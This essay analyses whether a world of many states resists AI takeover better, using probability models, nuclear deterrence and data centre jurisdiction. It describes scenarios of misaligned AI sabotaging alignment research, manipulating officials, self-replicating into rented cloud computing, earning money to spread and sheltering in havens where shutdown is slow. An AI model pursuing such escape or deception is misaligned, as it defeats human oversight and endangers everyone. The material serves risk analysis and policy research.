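# Does a Divided World Resist an AI Takeover Better? How the Answer Depends on the Takeover's Speed and Mode

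## Fragmentation, takeover speed and takeover mode

In an AI takeover, artificial intelligence systems take lasting control of humanity's future away from humans. The usual worry is about misaligned AI, which pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would not accept. Much of the work on this problem tries to prevent such a system from being created or from escaping human control. But the outcome would also depend on the state of the world at the time, and today the world has close to two hundred sovereign states, with separate armies, courts, police forces and power grids. Political fragmentation is this division of authority among many states that decide and act independently, whether or not they can also coordinate.

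People disagree about whether fragmentation would help the world resist an AI takeover. Defeating two hundred governments seems harder than defeating a single world government, and any country that held out could help the others recover. But two hundred governments also give an attacker more places to hide, and they are slow to agree. Both arguments are sound as far as they go. They assume different takeover speeds and modes, and the people who make them often leave those assumptions unstated.

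### Number, independence and coordination

"Fragmentation" combines the number of states, their independence from one another, and their ability to coordinate. Political scientists encountered the same combination when they studied American cities. In 1961 Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren described metropolitan areas as polycentric, meaning, as Ostrom restated it in *Polycentricity*, that they had many centres of decision making "formally independent of each other". The three wrote that whether such centres actually function independently "is an empirical question in particular cases" (quoted in McGinnis 2015, *Recognizing Varieties of Polycentric Governance*). McGinnis calls the number of centres multiplicity, and says that multiplicity alone does not make a system polycentric.

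The same caution applies to states. Ten countries that run their ministries on one supplier's AI may count as only one independent state. Coordination can also reduce independence. A shared monitoring network lets ten governments react together, but it gives an attacker a single network to corrupt. Governments that only exchange warnings and keep their own sensors and staff lose much less independence. Defence depends on the number of independent checks, meaning institutions that can detect and resist a takeover without the permission or help of one already captured. A state can be such a check, and so can a court or a newspaper inside it, but a state whose army takes its orders from a captured ally is not.

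*The polarity problem*, a draft paper, asks whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future, and suggests that a "multipolar" outcome, with several, would be safer for humans. "Multipolar" here refers to the number of AIs, not the number of states. A conclusion about the first does not carry over to the second, because one AI could operate in every country and a single world government could run dozens of rival systems.

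### Takeoff and takeover

Takeoff is the period in which AI abilities rise from roughly human level to far above it. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord measure its speed by how long it lasts. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days and slow if it took decades or centuries, and he expected a slow one to give governments time to react.

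Takeover speed, unlike takeoff speed, is the time from the first hostile step to the point where humans can no longer reverse the takeover, compared with the time humans need to notice and respond. Suppose a laboratory's system goes from human level to far beyond it in three weeks, but still runs on chips that other people own, in buildings that other people supply with power. Sotala (2016) points out in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that destroying civilisation would be of little use to an AI that depended on human-run power plants and could not build or run its own. Such a system has a reason to wait. It might make its first hostile move in the fourth week, by hiding a copy of itself, and then spend eight years earning money and getting factories built before it could do without people, so its takeover would take eight years despite the three-week takeoff.

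Sotala's main argument is that the mismatch can run the other way. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for one actor to dominate the world. A sudden leap in general intelligence is sufficient for gaining one quickly, but not necessary. Sotala imagines an AI that is better at biological attack than humanity is at biological defence, but only moderately good at logistics and manufacturing. It releases plagues, then uses legally purchased drone factories to build its own infrastructure and occupy what people have abandoned. The scenario depends heavily on attack being easier than defence in the field the AI picks. Sotala supports that premise by quoting the security writer Bruce Schneier, though Schneier adds in the same passage that society mostly still wins.

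A gradual takeoff might also leave one project far enough ahead to take over the world. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2019) put the chance of this at 30% or more even if AI progress resembled the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the pace. A few months later he found one of his key arguments "importantly flawed", as he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. The figure therefore deserves little weight, though the possibility does not depend on it.

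### Four routes to the same loss

Takeover mode is how humans lose control. In a decisive strike, an AI with a decisive strategic advantage disables or destroys human opposition before it can organise. In rogue replication, AI agents copy themselves, pay for or steal computing power, and run outside anyone's control. This is easiest in a haven, a jurisdiction where the authorities cannot or will not remove the agents. In hidden capture, an AI, or a small group using one, covertly takes over governments, armies or companies from within. In competitive drift, which most of the literature calls gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence through many separate decisions to rely on AI, without anyone planning it.

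A takeover's mode does not determine its speed. A hidden capture could take a weekend in a country where a handful of officers command an automated army, but a generation in one where the captor has to work through courts, ministries and elections. A decisive advantage also doesn't have to come from violence. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether the country that leads in AI could gain one through economic growth, without acting aggressively. That country may be firmly under human control, but a misaligned AI could follow the same path. The AI's rivals would end up as subordinate as if they had lost a war, without ever having had an attack to repel.

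So the question about fragmentation has to be whether, for a takeover of a given speed and mode, dividing authority among more states raises or lowers the chance that humans keep the power to direct their own future.

### Two ways of counting defenders

Suppose n states face the same attack and each holds out with probability p. Humanity's chance of resisting the takeover then depends on how many of those states it needs to hold out.

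In *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished two rules for goods that a community provides for itself. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest individual contribution counts. Under the weakest-link rule, only the smallest counts, so any member can keep the result low. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the difference with city walls. If a city has several walls, one behind another, its defense depends on the highest one, but if it has a single wall of uneven height, its defense depends on the lowest point.

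In *Why we need to focus on global public goods*, a commentary in Resources, the economist Scott Barrett compares an asteroid on course for Earth with smallpox. One capable country could deflect the asteroid for everybody, but eradicating smallpox required every country to succeed. The last endemic case was in Somalia in 1977, where health workers isolated the patient and vaccinated the people nearby. Had they failed, smallpox would still be circulating. Somalia's government fell in 1991, and Barrett doubted that the world could have eradicated the disease after that.

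An attacked state either holds or falls, which turns the two rules into simple probabilities. If one surviving state is enough, humanity loses only when all n fall. Each falls with probability 1 − p, and if the outcomes are independent, all of them fall with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If every state must hold, the chance of success is p multiplied by itself n times:

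p^n

The table compares a single state with ten, for a reliable kind of state (p = 0.9) and an unreliable kind (p = 0.2).

| Chance that each state holds | Number of states | Success if one survivor is enough | Success if every state must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 10 | almost 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.0000001 |

The two rules give the same result for one state but different results for ten equally good states. Under the best-shot rule, one surviving state is enough, so the attacker has to beat all ten, and each additional state raises humanity's chances. Under the weakest-link rule, every state must hold, so the attacker has to beat only one, and each additional state lowers humanity's chances. For humanity to have a 90% chance of resisting the takeover, each of the ten states needs a p of only about 0.21 under the best-shot rule,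 but about 0.99 under the weakest-link rule. A world of mostly poor governments can therefore do well under the best-shot rule, while a world of mostly excellent governments can do badly under the weakest-link rule.

A well-known argument for decentralisation shows how easily the choice of rule goes unnoticed. In *Polycentricity, Complexity, and the Commons*, Elinor Ostrom imagines a coast with several fisheries, where any policy change has a one in ten chance of failing. Under a single authority, the whole coast fails one time in ten. Under three "genuinely independent" authorities, all three fail together one time in a thousand (the article prints one in a hundred, which is the figure for two). Her conclusion is right for her purpose of avoiding the ruin of the entire coast, and she acknowledges that some authorities will still fail. But with three authorities, the chance that at least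 one fails rises from 10% to 27%. If the ruin of one fishery could spread along the coast, a single authority would be safer. Ostrom also lists difficulty managing resources larger than any one group's territory as a limit of highly decentralised systems.

The formulas treat states as interchangeable, which is an important simplification. A lone surviving island with no industry might be unable to help anyone else recover, so one survivor may not be enough. Many real cases probably lie between the two rules and require some number of capable survivors.

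They also hold p fixed as n grows, but governments may try less hard when more of them can share the work. Hirshleifer found that people underprovide more under the best-shot rule, and less under the weakest-link rule, than in the ordinary case where contributions add up. In Varian's model of best-shot defence, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work and the rest free-ride. That would weaken the redundancy that makes fragmentation attractive. Barrett is more hopeful where extinction is at stake, since a single country would gain enough from deflecting an asteroid to pay for the whole job. But his asteroid is visible 25 years ahead, and nobody doubts what it will do. A government has much weaker reasons to spend heavily against an AI whose hostility is still in dispute.

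When safety depends on the weakest link, a divided world can fail even if no government is negligent or malicious. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider well-meaning agents, any one of whom can take a step that affects everyone. If each acts on its own judgement, someone takes the step more often than is best. For example, if ten governments each have an independent 10% chance of releasing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one releases it is about 65%.

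Both formulas also multiply the states' probabilities together, which is valid only if the fall of one state does not change the odds for the others. This independence assumption is still to be tested, and it would be false if several defenders could fail at once for the same reason (a common-cause failure).

### Takeover time and response time

Both formulas assume that the defenders get a chance to act. Early on 17 February 2014, the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight to Rome told ground control that he had hijacked the aircraft and was taking it to Geneva. He landed there at 6:02 a.m. without an escort from the Swiss Air Force, which did not fly before 8 a.m. on weekdays. Farhang and Grossklags (2017) use the case in *When to Invest in Security?* to distinguish three durations. Protection time is how long the attacker needs to succeed, detection time is how long the defender needs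 to notice, and reaction time is how long the defender needs after that to restore safety. The hijacker's announcement cut the detection time to almost nothing, but the Swiss still could not react before he landed.

For a takeover, the corresponding measure is a ratio:

takeover time ÷ response time

Response time here is the time defenders need to notice a takeover attempt plus the time they need to act. If governments need two weeks to respond, the ratio of takeover time to response time is about 0.14 for a two-day strike and about 4 for a two-month one. When the ratio is well above one, defenders can act before the point of no return, and the number of states starts to matter in one of the two ways described. When it is far below one, no defender can act in time. Neither formula then applies, because both assume that defenders get to make an attempt, and more states would add almost no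 safety.

Data thefts show that a defender can lose this race before knowing it has begun. Farhang and Grossklags searched a public database of security incidents up to 2016 and found very few with usable timings. Four had definite figures for how long the intruders took to extract data and how long the victim took to discover the breach. Extraction took 7 days and discovery 10 in the first case, 2 and 15 days in the second, two weeks and a month in the third, and two months and a year in the fourth. The ratio was below one every time, even without counting the time needed to respond. Four old cases cannot establish a rate for today's networks, but they do show that an attack can take two months and still finish before the victim notices it.

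Engineers who design security for nuclear sites use the same comparison. Sandia National Laboratories (2024), an American nuclear weapons laboratory, teaches in its training slides that the response force must reach the target in less time than the intruder still needs. The clock starts at detection ("There is no delay without detection"), so a thick door gives the response force no extra time if the intruder is already through it when the alarm sounds.

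By this maxim, a hidden capture that takes ten years and goes unnoticed for eleven has a ratio below one, so it can no more be countered than a two-day strike, however many courts and ministries the captor had to work through. Calendar time is therefore a poor guide here. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* reports that some critics of Bostrom's definitions made a related complaint about takeoff and proposed measuring it by the work required to align the systems instead of by the clock.

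Fragmentation can itself change the ratio. With more governments watching, one may raise the alarm earlier, but if they must agree before anyone acts, the negotiations add to the response time. When any one capable state can stop the takeover alone, the response time is that of the fastest such state, so additional states can shorten it but not lengthen it. When the response needs every state, it takes as long as the slowest one.

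## The view that a fast, decisive takeover makes fragmentation irrelevant

The fast-takeover view holds that advanced AI could well complete a takeover before any government can respond. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems take over the work of AI research.
2. The leading project's abilities then compound, and its lead over everyone else grows.
3. The lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage.
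4. A misaligned AI with that advantage acts before separate governments can notice, decide and respond.
5. Borders therefore add no defence.

Much of the writing behind these steps is about one state using AI to defeat another. A misaligned AI becomes relevant when the winning state loses control of its own system. Reasoning about states does not always apply to an AI, and the difference becomes important when nuclear weapons are involved.

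### From automated research to a decisive advantage

Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* traces the idea of self-improving AI to the statistician I. J. Good, who noted in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one, and so on until humans were far behind. Early stages of this process may already be under way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points to the crucial role that AI coding agents now have in AI engineering.

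*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, quantifies the compounding. By September 2027, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, runs 300,000 copies of an AI researcher at about fifty times human thinking speed and makes a year's worth of ordinary algorithmic progress every week. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind, which at OpenBrain's pace is worth more than eight years of ordinary progress.

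Bostrom had described the same effect in *Superintelligence* (2014), which coined the term "decisive strategic advantage". A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans in almost every field. According to Katja Grace's chapter summary, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), if progress towards superintelligence accelerates, a project that starts just behind the leader may be far behind by the time the leader achieves it. People disagree about how large a lead an AI would need. Grace includes a dissent from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that new technologies usually spread before a small group can use them to dominate the world.

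An actor with such an advantage might also choose not to use it. For several years after 1945 only the United States had practical atomic weapons, and Pimpale recounts that some senior officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it caught up. Eisenhower refused: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." Bostrom doubts that an AI would show similar restraint. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* explains his view that an AI might not share the caution of people, who are wary of staking everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, or of states, which will rarely risk all their territory to gain a tenth more.

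In November 2025, Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and Behrens examined what this would mean for other countries in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*. They assume that governments fail to coordinate and that access to AI overwhelmingly determines who prevails. In their model, the race between superpowers ends in one of three ways: one state gains a decisive advantage, an AI escapes control and kills or permanently disempowers humanity, or a state that is falling behind starts a major war. Middle powers have little chance of competing and are "largely unable to unilaterally pressure superpowers" to stop. They can ally with a superpower, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager", but this succeeds only if the superpower wins the race, keeps control of its AI, avoids a devastating war and then chooses to respect its ally's sovereignty.

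This result concerns only a single middle power's ability to stop a superpower from building the system. It leaves open what several middle powers could do together, and it does not test how they would fare against the AI itself. Amadori and colleagues also say that the future becomes harder to predict if progress stalls before AI can automate AI research. Forethought is more hopeful about the period before superintelligence. It advises middle powers to build factories, robots and semiconductor plants while they still can, and to maintain the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, because these would give them leverage.

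### The slow phase in *AI 2027*

The takeover in the "race" ending of *AI 2027* is only partly fast. AI goes from matching the best programmers in March 2027 to surpassing humans at every cognitive task in December. In mid-2030 it attacks with a dozen biological weapons, and most people die within hours. But the AI gains much of its power in meetings, and almost three years pass between its first acts of sabotage and the attack.

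In September 2027 OpenBrain finds signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is secretly sabotaging research into how to align it. A whistleblower leaks the findings in October. European leaders demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the model, so two changed votes would have stopped it.

In November Agent-4 builds a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's aims instead of the company's. China offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty, but the American president refuses because the United States is winning. By December Agent-5 is advising members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders. It could attempt an open coup, but humans could still probably "pull the plug", so it keeps earning their trust. AI 2027 describes December as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible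 chance of controlling their future. Agent-5 then reaches an understanding with its equally misaligned Chinese counterpart and builds a robot economy over the next two years.

The takeover time is therefore about four months, from September to December 2027. Foreign governments learn of the danger roughly a month in. They have time to act, and they do, but they fail because they have no leverage over the United States. The computers are there, the US government wants to keep them running, and other states could switch them off only by attacking a nuclear power. In the terms used earlier, the AI first captures a company and a government, then carries out its decisive strike.

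Outside checks might have worked in those months if other countries had held something OpenBrain needed. Forethought mentions one such arrangement, which is to put American data centres where others could easily attack them. Yet the division between states also did harm. Foreign governments raised the alarm, but each time the committee or the president considered stopping, the argument for continuing was that China was only two or three months behind.

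A scenario cannot show how likely any of this is. *AI 2027* says its writers are not particularly attached to this version, and it compares guessing such an AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. In July 2025 its median forecast was moved back by a year and a half. The scenario does show that an AI could gain ability very fast and still need months and human consent to take over. A real AI might not need that consent. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, which *Superintelligence 8* summarises, the AI may begin its open phase by killing humans to remove the opposition.

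### Nuclear arsenals in several hands

The most serious difficulty for the view that a fast takeover makes fragmentation irrelevant is that nine states have nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued in a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez that even a rival with a massive lead in AI cannot fully impose its will on a country that can answer an attack with a devastating nuclear strike. To remove that ability, the rival would have to destroy every weapon at once, cut the communications between leaders and launch crews, or build missile defences good enough to stop the retaliatory strike.

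Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They can stay submerged for months in an ocean of tens of millions of square miles. Seawater blocks radar, so searchers have to rely on sound, but the sea distorts sound and engineers design submarines to be quiet. Nuclear submarines are so hard to hear that they sometimes collide with each other. A single one may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker has to find every submarine.

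Missile launchers on trucks look more vulnerable, because machine learning is good at picking out vehicles in satellite images. But their crews can move at night or under cloud, hang netting over roads and set out decoys. These measures are cheap and do not require advanced AI. The attacker also cannot rehearse a first strike against the real target, so it can never be sure that its methods will work.

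The weakest-link rule works against the attacker here, because every part of its strike must succeed. If it has a 99% chance of destroying each of forty submarines, and those chances are independent, it has only a 67% chance of destroying all forty. Every additional nuclear state adds more weapons to find and another command network to break into, whereas a world government might have just one such network. The number of networks matters because cyberattack is perhaps the most plausible way to prevent retaliation, according to Winter-Levy and Lalwani. A bunker 700 metres underground protects the leaders inside, but not the digital links to their weapons. The chances are no longer independent, however, if one discovery exposes many targets at once, as a new method of detecting submarines would.

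Other analysts expect AI to overcome these obstacles. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner: "The military advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) suggest that AI-based intelligence could locate the weapons and autonomous weapons could knock out command systems very quickly. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon disagrees, because he thinks countermeasures could thwart such attacks and even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. They add that humans may be no better placed to judge this than gorillas are to judge how humans might defeat gorillas. That is a good reason to be uncertain about the outcome, but it does not support Aschenbrenner's confidence.

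A fast takeoff makes the defender's position worse. For Winter-Levy, the critical comparison is between how fast AI progress turns into military advantage and how fast threatened states adapt. Some adaptation is very slow. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the American Columbia-class submarine, which formally began construction in 2020 and should be finished in 2031. If an AI discovered a flaw in the design, the navy might need a decade to replace it, though it could deploy decoys much sooner. The threatened state might also not realise that anything had changed. It would probably notice a rival filling the ocean with sensors, but not one that had become much better at analysing data it already had.

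All of this concerns states threatening other states, but some of the obstacles would hinder a misaligned AI just as much. Seawater would still block its radar, and it could not rehearse the strike either. Other obstacles would limit an AI only while it has to work through presidents and armies. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that a president would launch hundreds of nuclear weapons because a computer system had supposedly found all of China's. They also note that armed forces take far longer to adopt a technology than engineers take to invent it, and that American leaders did not think the public would tolerate a first strike on the Soviet Union.

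A model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps to show how much the attacker's identity matters. A first strike succeeds with probability π and gains the attacker something worth V. If it fails, the attacker suffers retaliation that costs D. The strike itself costs I either way, and waiting is worth nothing. Striking first therefore pays if

πV − (1 − π)D − I > 0

Solving for π gives the certainty that the attacker needs:

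π > (D + I) ÷ (V + D)

If I is negligible, an attacker must be 99% sure of success when the losses from retaliation would be ninety-nine times the value of victory, but only 20% sure when they would be a quarter of that value. Governments have cities to lose, so their D is enormous. An AI's D depends on what it needs in order to keep running. While it relies on human power stations and chip factories, a nuclear war could destroy it too. Once it has its own industry and copies in many protected places, it has much less to fear, and a gamble that no government would take could become attractive. Even then, it might prefer to wait if its chances were still improving, as the AI does in *AI 2027*. The model leaves this out because it gives waiting a value of zero.

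Nuclear retaliation also requires a target. If an unexplained epidemic broke out in a dozen cities at once, a submarine captain would not know whom to strike. If the AI responsible ran in data centres around the world, some of the right targets would be in the captain's own country. In *AI 2027*, the AI does not have to find every submarine before it attacks. Their crews are among the few who survive the epidemic, and drones kill them later.

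The threat of retaliation therefore deters a rival state much more reliably than it deters a misaligned AI. But nuclear weapons can also destroy data centres and the power stations that supply them. A state with its own arsenal could disable an AI in another country without that country's permission. This makes the state an independent check on the AI, although a strike could start a nuclear war. The state can provide this check only while the AI depends on a few large sites whose locations are known.

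### What rivalry does before the takeover begins

Even if fragmentation made no difference during a takeover, it could affect whether one happens. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that rivalry between states makes losing control of AI more likely. For the sake of argument, they assume, as the case for racing does, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and act rationally to protect themselves.

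On those assumptions, they reason, a race is extremely dangerous. A system that could defeat every army would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and it would be unusually hard to control. If AI improved gradually, rivals would have time to catch up or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires a very rapid jump in abilities. Control methods that worked before the jump might fail after it, and developers would have very little time to invent new ones. Competition would also push states to move resources from control research to capabilities research.

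Their numerical example shows why a government might race anyway. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of a loss of control that threatens human survival. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, leading either to loss of control or to Chinese domination. It considers both outcomes equally bad, so it prefers the 10% risk. This choice is rational for a government that puts its own survival first, but it exposes everyone else to the same 10% risk.

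Fear of the consequences restrains the leader in an AI race less than it restrains states in a nuclear standoff. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a state that loses the race cannot credibly retaliate, so the leader has less reason to hold back. But if the leader's AI is misaligned, the loser suffers too. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* likewise says that a misaligned American superintelligence could disempower both the United States and China.

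Katzke and Futerman nevertheless think that states can avoid a race, because they see it as a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each of two states gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does best by matching its rival's choice, and should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than one-in-nine likely to do the same. The numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, each state would do better by racing whatever its rival did.

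The disagreement is therefore about how much governments value victory relative to safety for both sides. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) finds that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest when the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence would exceed what the state expects to gain from supremacy. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, which leaves room for trust.

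This counts less against fragmentation if the states coordinate. Separate states could agree to hold back and verify each other's compliance without uniting. Political unity would not end every race either, because companies compete within a single country. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026) describes a scenario in which two American developers are only a month behind a third. A world government would remove the fear of a foreign victory, the most powerful excuse for haste in *AI 2027*, but it would still have to restrain its own companies.

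Defenders of a world with many developers can reply that more projects mean a better chance of at least one safe system. If each of five projects has an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%. But the chance that at least one produces an unsafe system is 99.8%, so the reply works only if a safe AI can contain the unsafe ones. In a fast takeover it would have no time to do so, because the first project to finish would decide the outcome. Humanity's chance would be that project's 30%, or less if racing had made it careless, however many others were close behind. The reply becomes stronger as takeoff slows. Pimpale expects systems built like today's language models to take months or years to become strongly superintelligent, during which several projects could advance together.

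*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* roughly estimates a one-in-four chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if one state tries to dominate the world through superintelligence, and a three-in-four chance if the attempt is instead to create a balance among several states. These are one person's guesses. The second category also includes a plan in which the nuclear powers move all frontier AI development to a single, jointly inspected complex of data centres. The estimates therefore favour cooperation over racing, but they are little evidence of whether more states are better than fewer.

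### Where the number of states stops mattering

The fast-takeover view is right that dividing authority among more states adds no protection against an AI that can either finish before any state acts or defeat any state's response, and that no longer needs anything a state could withhold or destroy. A world government would also lose to such an AI, so this argument gives no reason to create one.

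An AI could be far more intelligent than any human and still not be in that situation. The AI in *AI 2027* needs government permission, human labour and factories for some time after its abilities surpass ours. Until it can do without them, a country that hosts its data centres, supplies its chips or could bomb its power stations may be able to stop it. A country that can do none of these things has little more power over the outcome than a province of a world state would.

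## The view that slow-spreading rogue AI makes havens the main weakness

An AI too weak for a decisive strike might still spread through rogue replication. On this view, political fragmentation is the main weakness, because agents can survive in one country whose government doesn't remove them, even if almost every other government does. From there they could multiply and send copies back to the other countries, much as smallpox could have returned from any single country where it survived.

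### What a rogue population needs

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which does nothing until it runs on a computer. The most capable models need many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. A rogue population therefore needs the money to buy computing power, or a way to steal it, and somewhere to run where nobody removes it.

In ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of new technologies, described how a rogue AI could begin to spread. It could arrange to run on a cloud company's rented computers, where its developer could no longer switch it off. The cloud company might leave it running because it had a paying customer or did not know what it was hosting. The AI could then spread by hacking into more machines or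 by acquiring money such as Bitcoin.

A rogue AI could spend its earnings on computing power to run more agents, which could then earn more money. If an agent earns $3 an hour and its hardware costs $2, two agents have enough left over to pay for a third. But that surplus may be hard to keep. Companies running similar AI systems legally would sell the same services, pushing prices down towards the cost of the hardware. Rogue agents would also have to pay to stay hidden. They might earn more from theft and fraud, but those crimes would attract the police.

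The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls AI that can keep itself going a "sovereign agent". Its *Sovereign Agents* describes agents outside human control that "pursue open-ended, evolving survival" (quoted in Hermes 2026, *Guilty On Two Counts*). If copies of an agent differ from one another, removal will tend to leave those that are hardest to find, and they will produce the next generation. A government that removes most of the rogue agents in its territory this year may therefore find the same methods less effective next year.

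### How one haven can undo removal elsewhere

Suppose that the agents in every country add 20% to their number each month, and that the authorities then remove a share r of them. Each month multiplies the population by

1.2 × (1 − r)

The population shrinks if r is above about 17% and grows if r is below that. For any monthly growth rate g, the threshold is g ÷ (1 + g). So a government can shrink the population without finding every agent, as long as it removes agents faster than they replace themselves.

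Suppose most countries remove 30% of their rogue AI agents each month, but one haven removes only 5%. At the start there are 10,000 agents, 100 of them in the haven, and none move between countries.

| Time | Agents in the haven | Agents elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| 1 year | 480 | 1,220 | 1,700 |
| 2 years | 2,320 | 150 | 2,470 |
| 3 years | 11,180 | 20 | 11,200 |

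After a year, the total number of agents has fallen by 83%, and governments could easily conclude that they were winning. The total keeps falling for another four months, but by the end of the third year it is higher than at the start, and almost all of the agents are in one country, the haven. If agents can also move between countries, which is the realistic case, they keep spreading from the haven, so the other governments can never stop searching.

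The rates are invented, but the same pattern appears whenever agents multiply faster than the authorities remove them in one place that has room for more. That place eventually determines the size of the whole population.

The example also shows how even slow spread can be too fast for diplomacy. The number of AI agents in the haven doubles about every five months. If other governments need two years to persuade or force the haven to act, it will have 23 times as many agents by the time they succeed.

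### The chance that no state is a haven

If every state has to deny shelter, the weakest-link formula applies. Suppose there are 190 states and each has a 99% chance of denying shelter to rogue AI. The chance that none of them is a haven is 0.99 to the 190th power, or about 15%, and on average there would be about two havens. For a 90% chance of having none, each state could have no more than about a 1 in 1,800 chance of giving shelter.

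Most states, however, have too little computing power to sustain a large population of advanced AI agents. If only 10 have enough, and each again has a 99% chance of denying shelter, the chance that none is a haven rises to about 90%. The strength of the argument therefore depends much more on the number of countries with substantial computing power than on the total number of countries.

Both results assume that states decide independently, but havens could be less likely if they don't. If the other 189 governments always copied one government that was 99% reliable, the chance of having no haven would be 99%. A frightening incident might have a similar effect by convincing many governments at once to ban hosting. Rivalry could make havens more likely, since a ban in one country makes hosting more profitable in others.

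The 99% figure also combines two different problems. Some governments would be unable to remove rogue agents because they lack skilled staff or don't control all of their territory. Others would be unwilling because the agents pay well, attack a rival, or seem harmless. A world government would end the rivalry between states, which is one motive for sheltering agents, but it would not make regions that national police cannot enter today any easier to inspect. Comparing 190 states that are each 99% reliable with one world government that is also 99% reliable therefore overrates the world government, which would have to cover all the same places.

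### Where the computing power is

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, cite an industry estimate that 54% of the world's data centre capacity is in the United States. They also collected public information, up to the third quarter of 2024, on 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 other countries. The projects represent about $360 billion of investment.

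More than one government may have legal authority over a data centre. A state can claim authority over what happens on its territory and over its own nationals and companies abroad. If an American company operates a data centre in Brazil, both Brazil and the United States may be able to give the company orders.

American companies operate 18% of the 775 projects, but 48% of them by investment value, which Richardson and colleagues use as a rough measure of computing power. For projects described as being for AI, the American share by value is 56%. Adding the capacity inside the United States gives an estimate of how much of the world's computing power American law might reach:

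0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

If one government could order the removal of rogue agents from three-quarters of the world's computing power, far fewer governments would have to cooperate, and the argument about havens would be much weaker. But the estimate is rough, because the operator is unknown for 36% of the investment value and China discloses too little about its data centres for the dataset to cover them properly. The American share could be higher than 48%, since American companies operate about three-quarters of the value for which the operator is known, or lower, if many of the missing Chinese sites have Chinese operators.

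The share by value indicates how large a rogue AI population could become, but it doesn't measure the number of hiding places, which depends on the count of sites, large and small. By count, more than four-fifths of the projects have no known American operator, and 53% have no known operator at all. In India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa, Richardson and colleagues found more than $10 billion of projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator. The United States can't give orders in these places, so their own governments would have to act. That alone doesn't make them havens, because those governments may be able to do so.

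A government can also have legal authority over a site without the power to act on it. Richardson and colleagues note that several governments can have overlapping claims to one site, and that the result depends on enforcement, treaties and whether the company cooperates. The American and Chinese laws they mention compel companies to hand over data stored abroad. Ordering a company to shut down machines in another country would be a bigger step, and the host government might object.

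Even inside the United States, the authorities might be too slow. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, October 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut off an escaped AI's electricity. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. They might not know which building the AI was running in. Cutting off that building's grid power might not work either, because on-site backup power kept data centres running on two recent occasions when their grid connection failed. Colgan and colleagues add that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how to carry out that decision.

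A country with slow courts and no plan could therefore be a haven for the first crucial weeks, so an estimate of 99% reliability looks too high for the country with the most computing power. If one of the ten states that matter is only 70% reliable and the other nine are 99% reliable, the chance of having no haven falls from 90% to 64%. If the unreliable state is a superpower, no other state can compel it to improve.

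### The comparison with offshore finance

Tax havens show how a few jurisdictions can undo the efforts of many. Some are so small that financial secrecy is their main export. When most countries tax and report foreign deposits, the money moves to those that don't, and each government that tightens its rules makes the remaining havens more attractive.

A haven for AI needs much more than a favourable law. An island with a few thousand inhabitants can hold billions of dollars because a bank account is an entry in a ledger, but thousands of advanced AI agents need chips, cooling and a reliable power supply. Few small islands have these, and they are hard to hide. These requirements support the calculation with 10 states over the one with 190.

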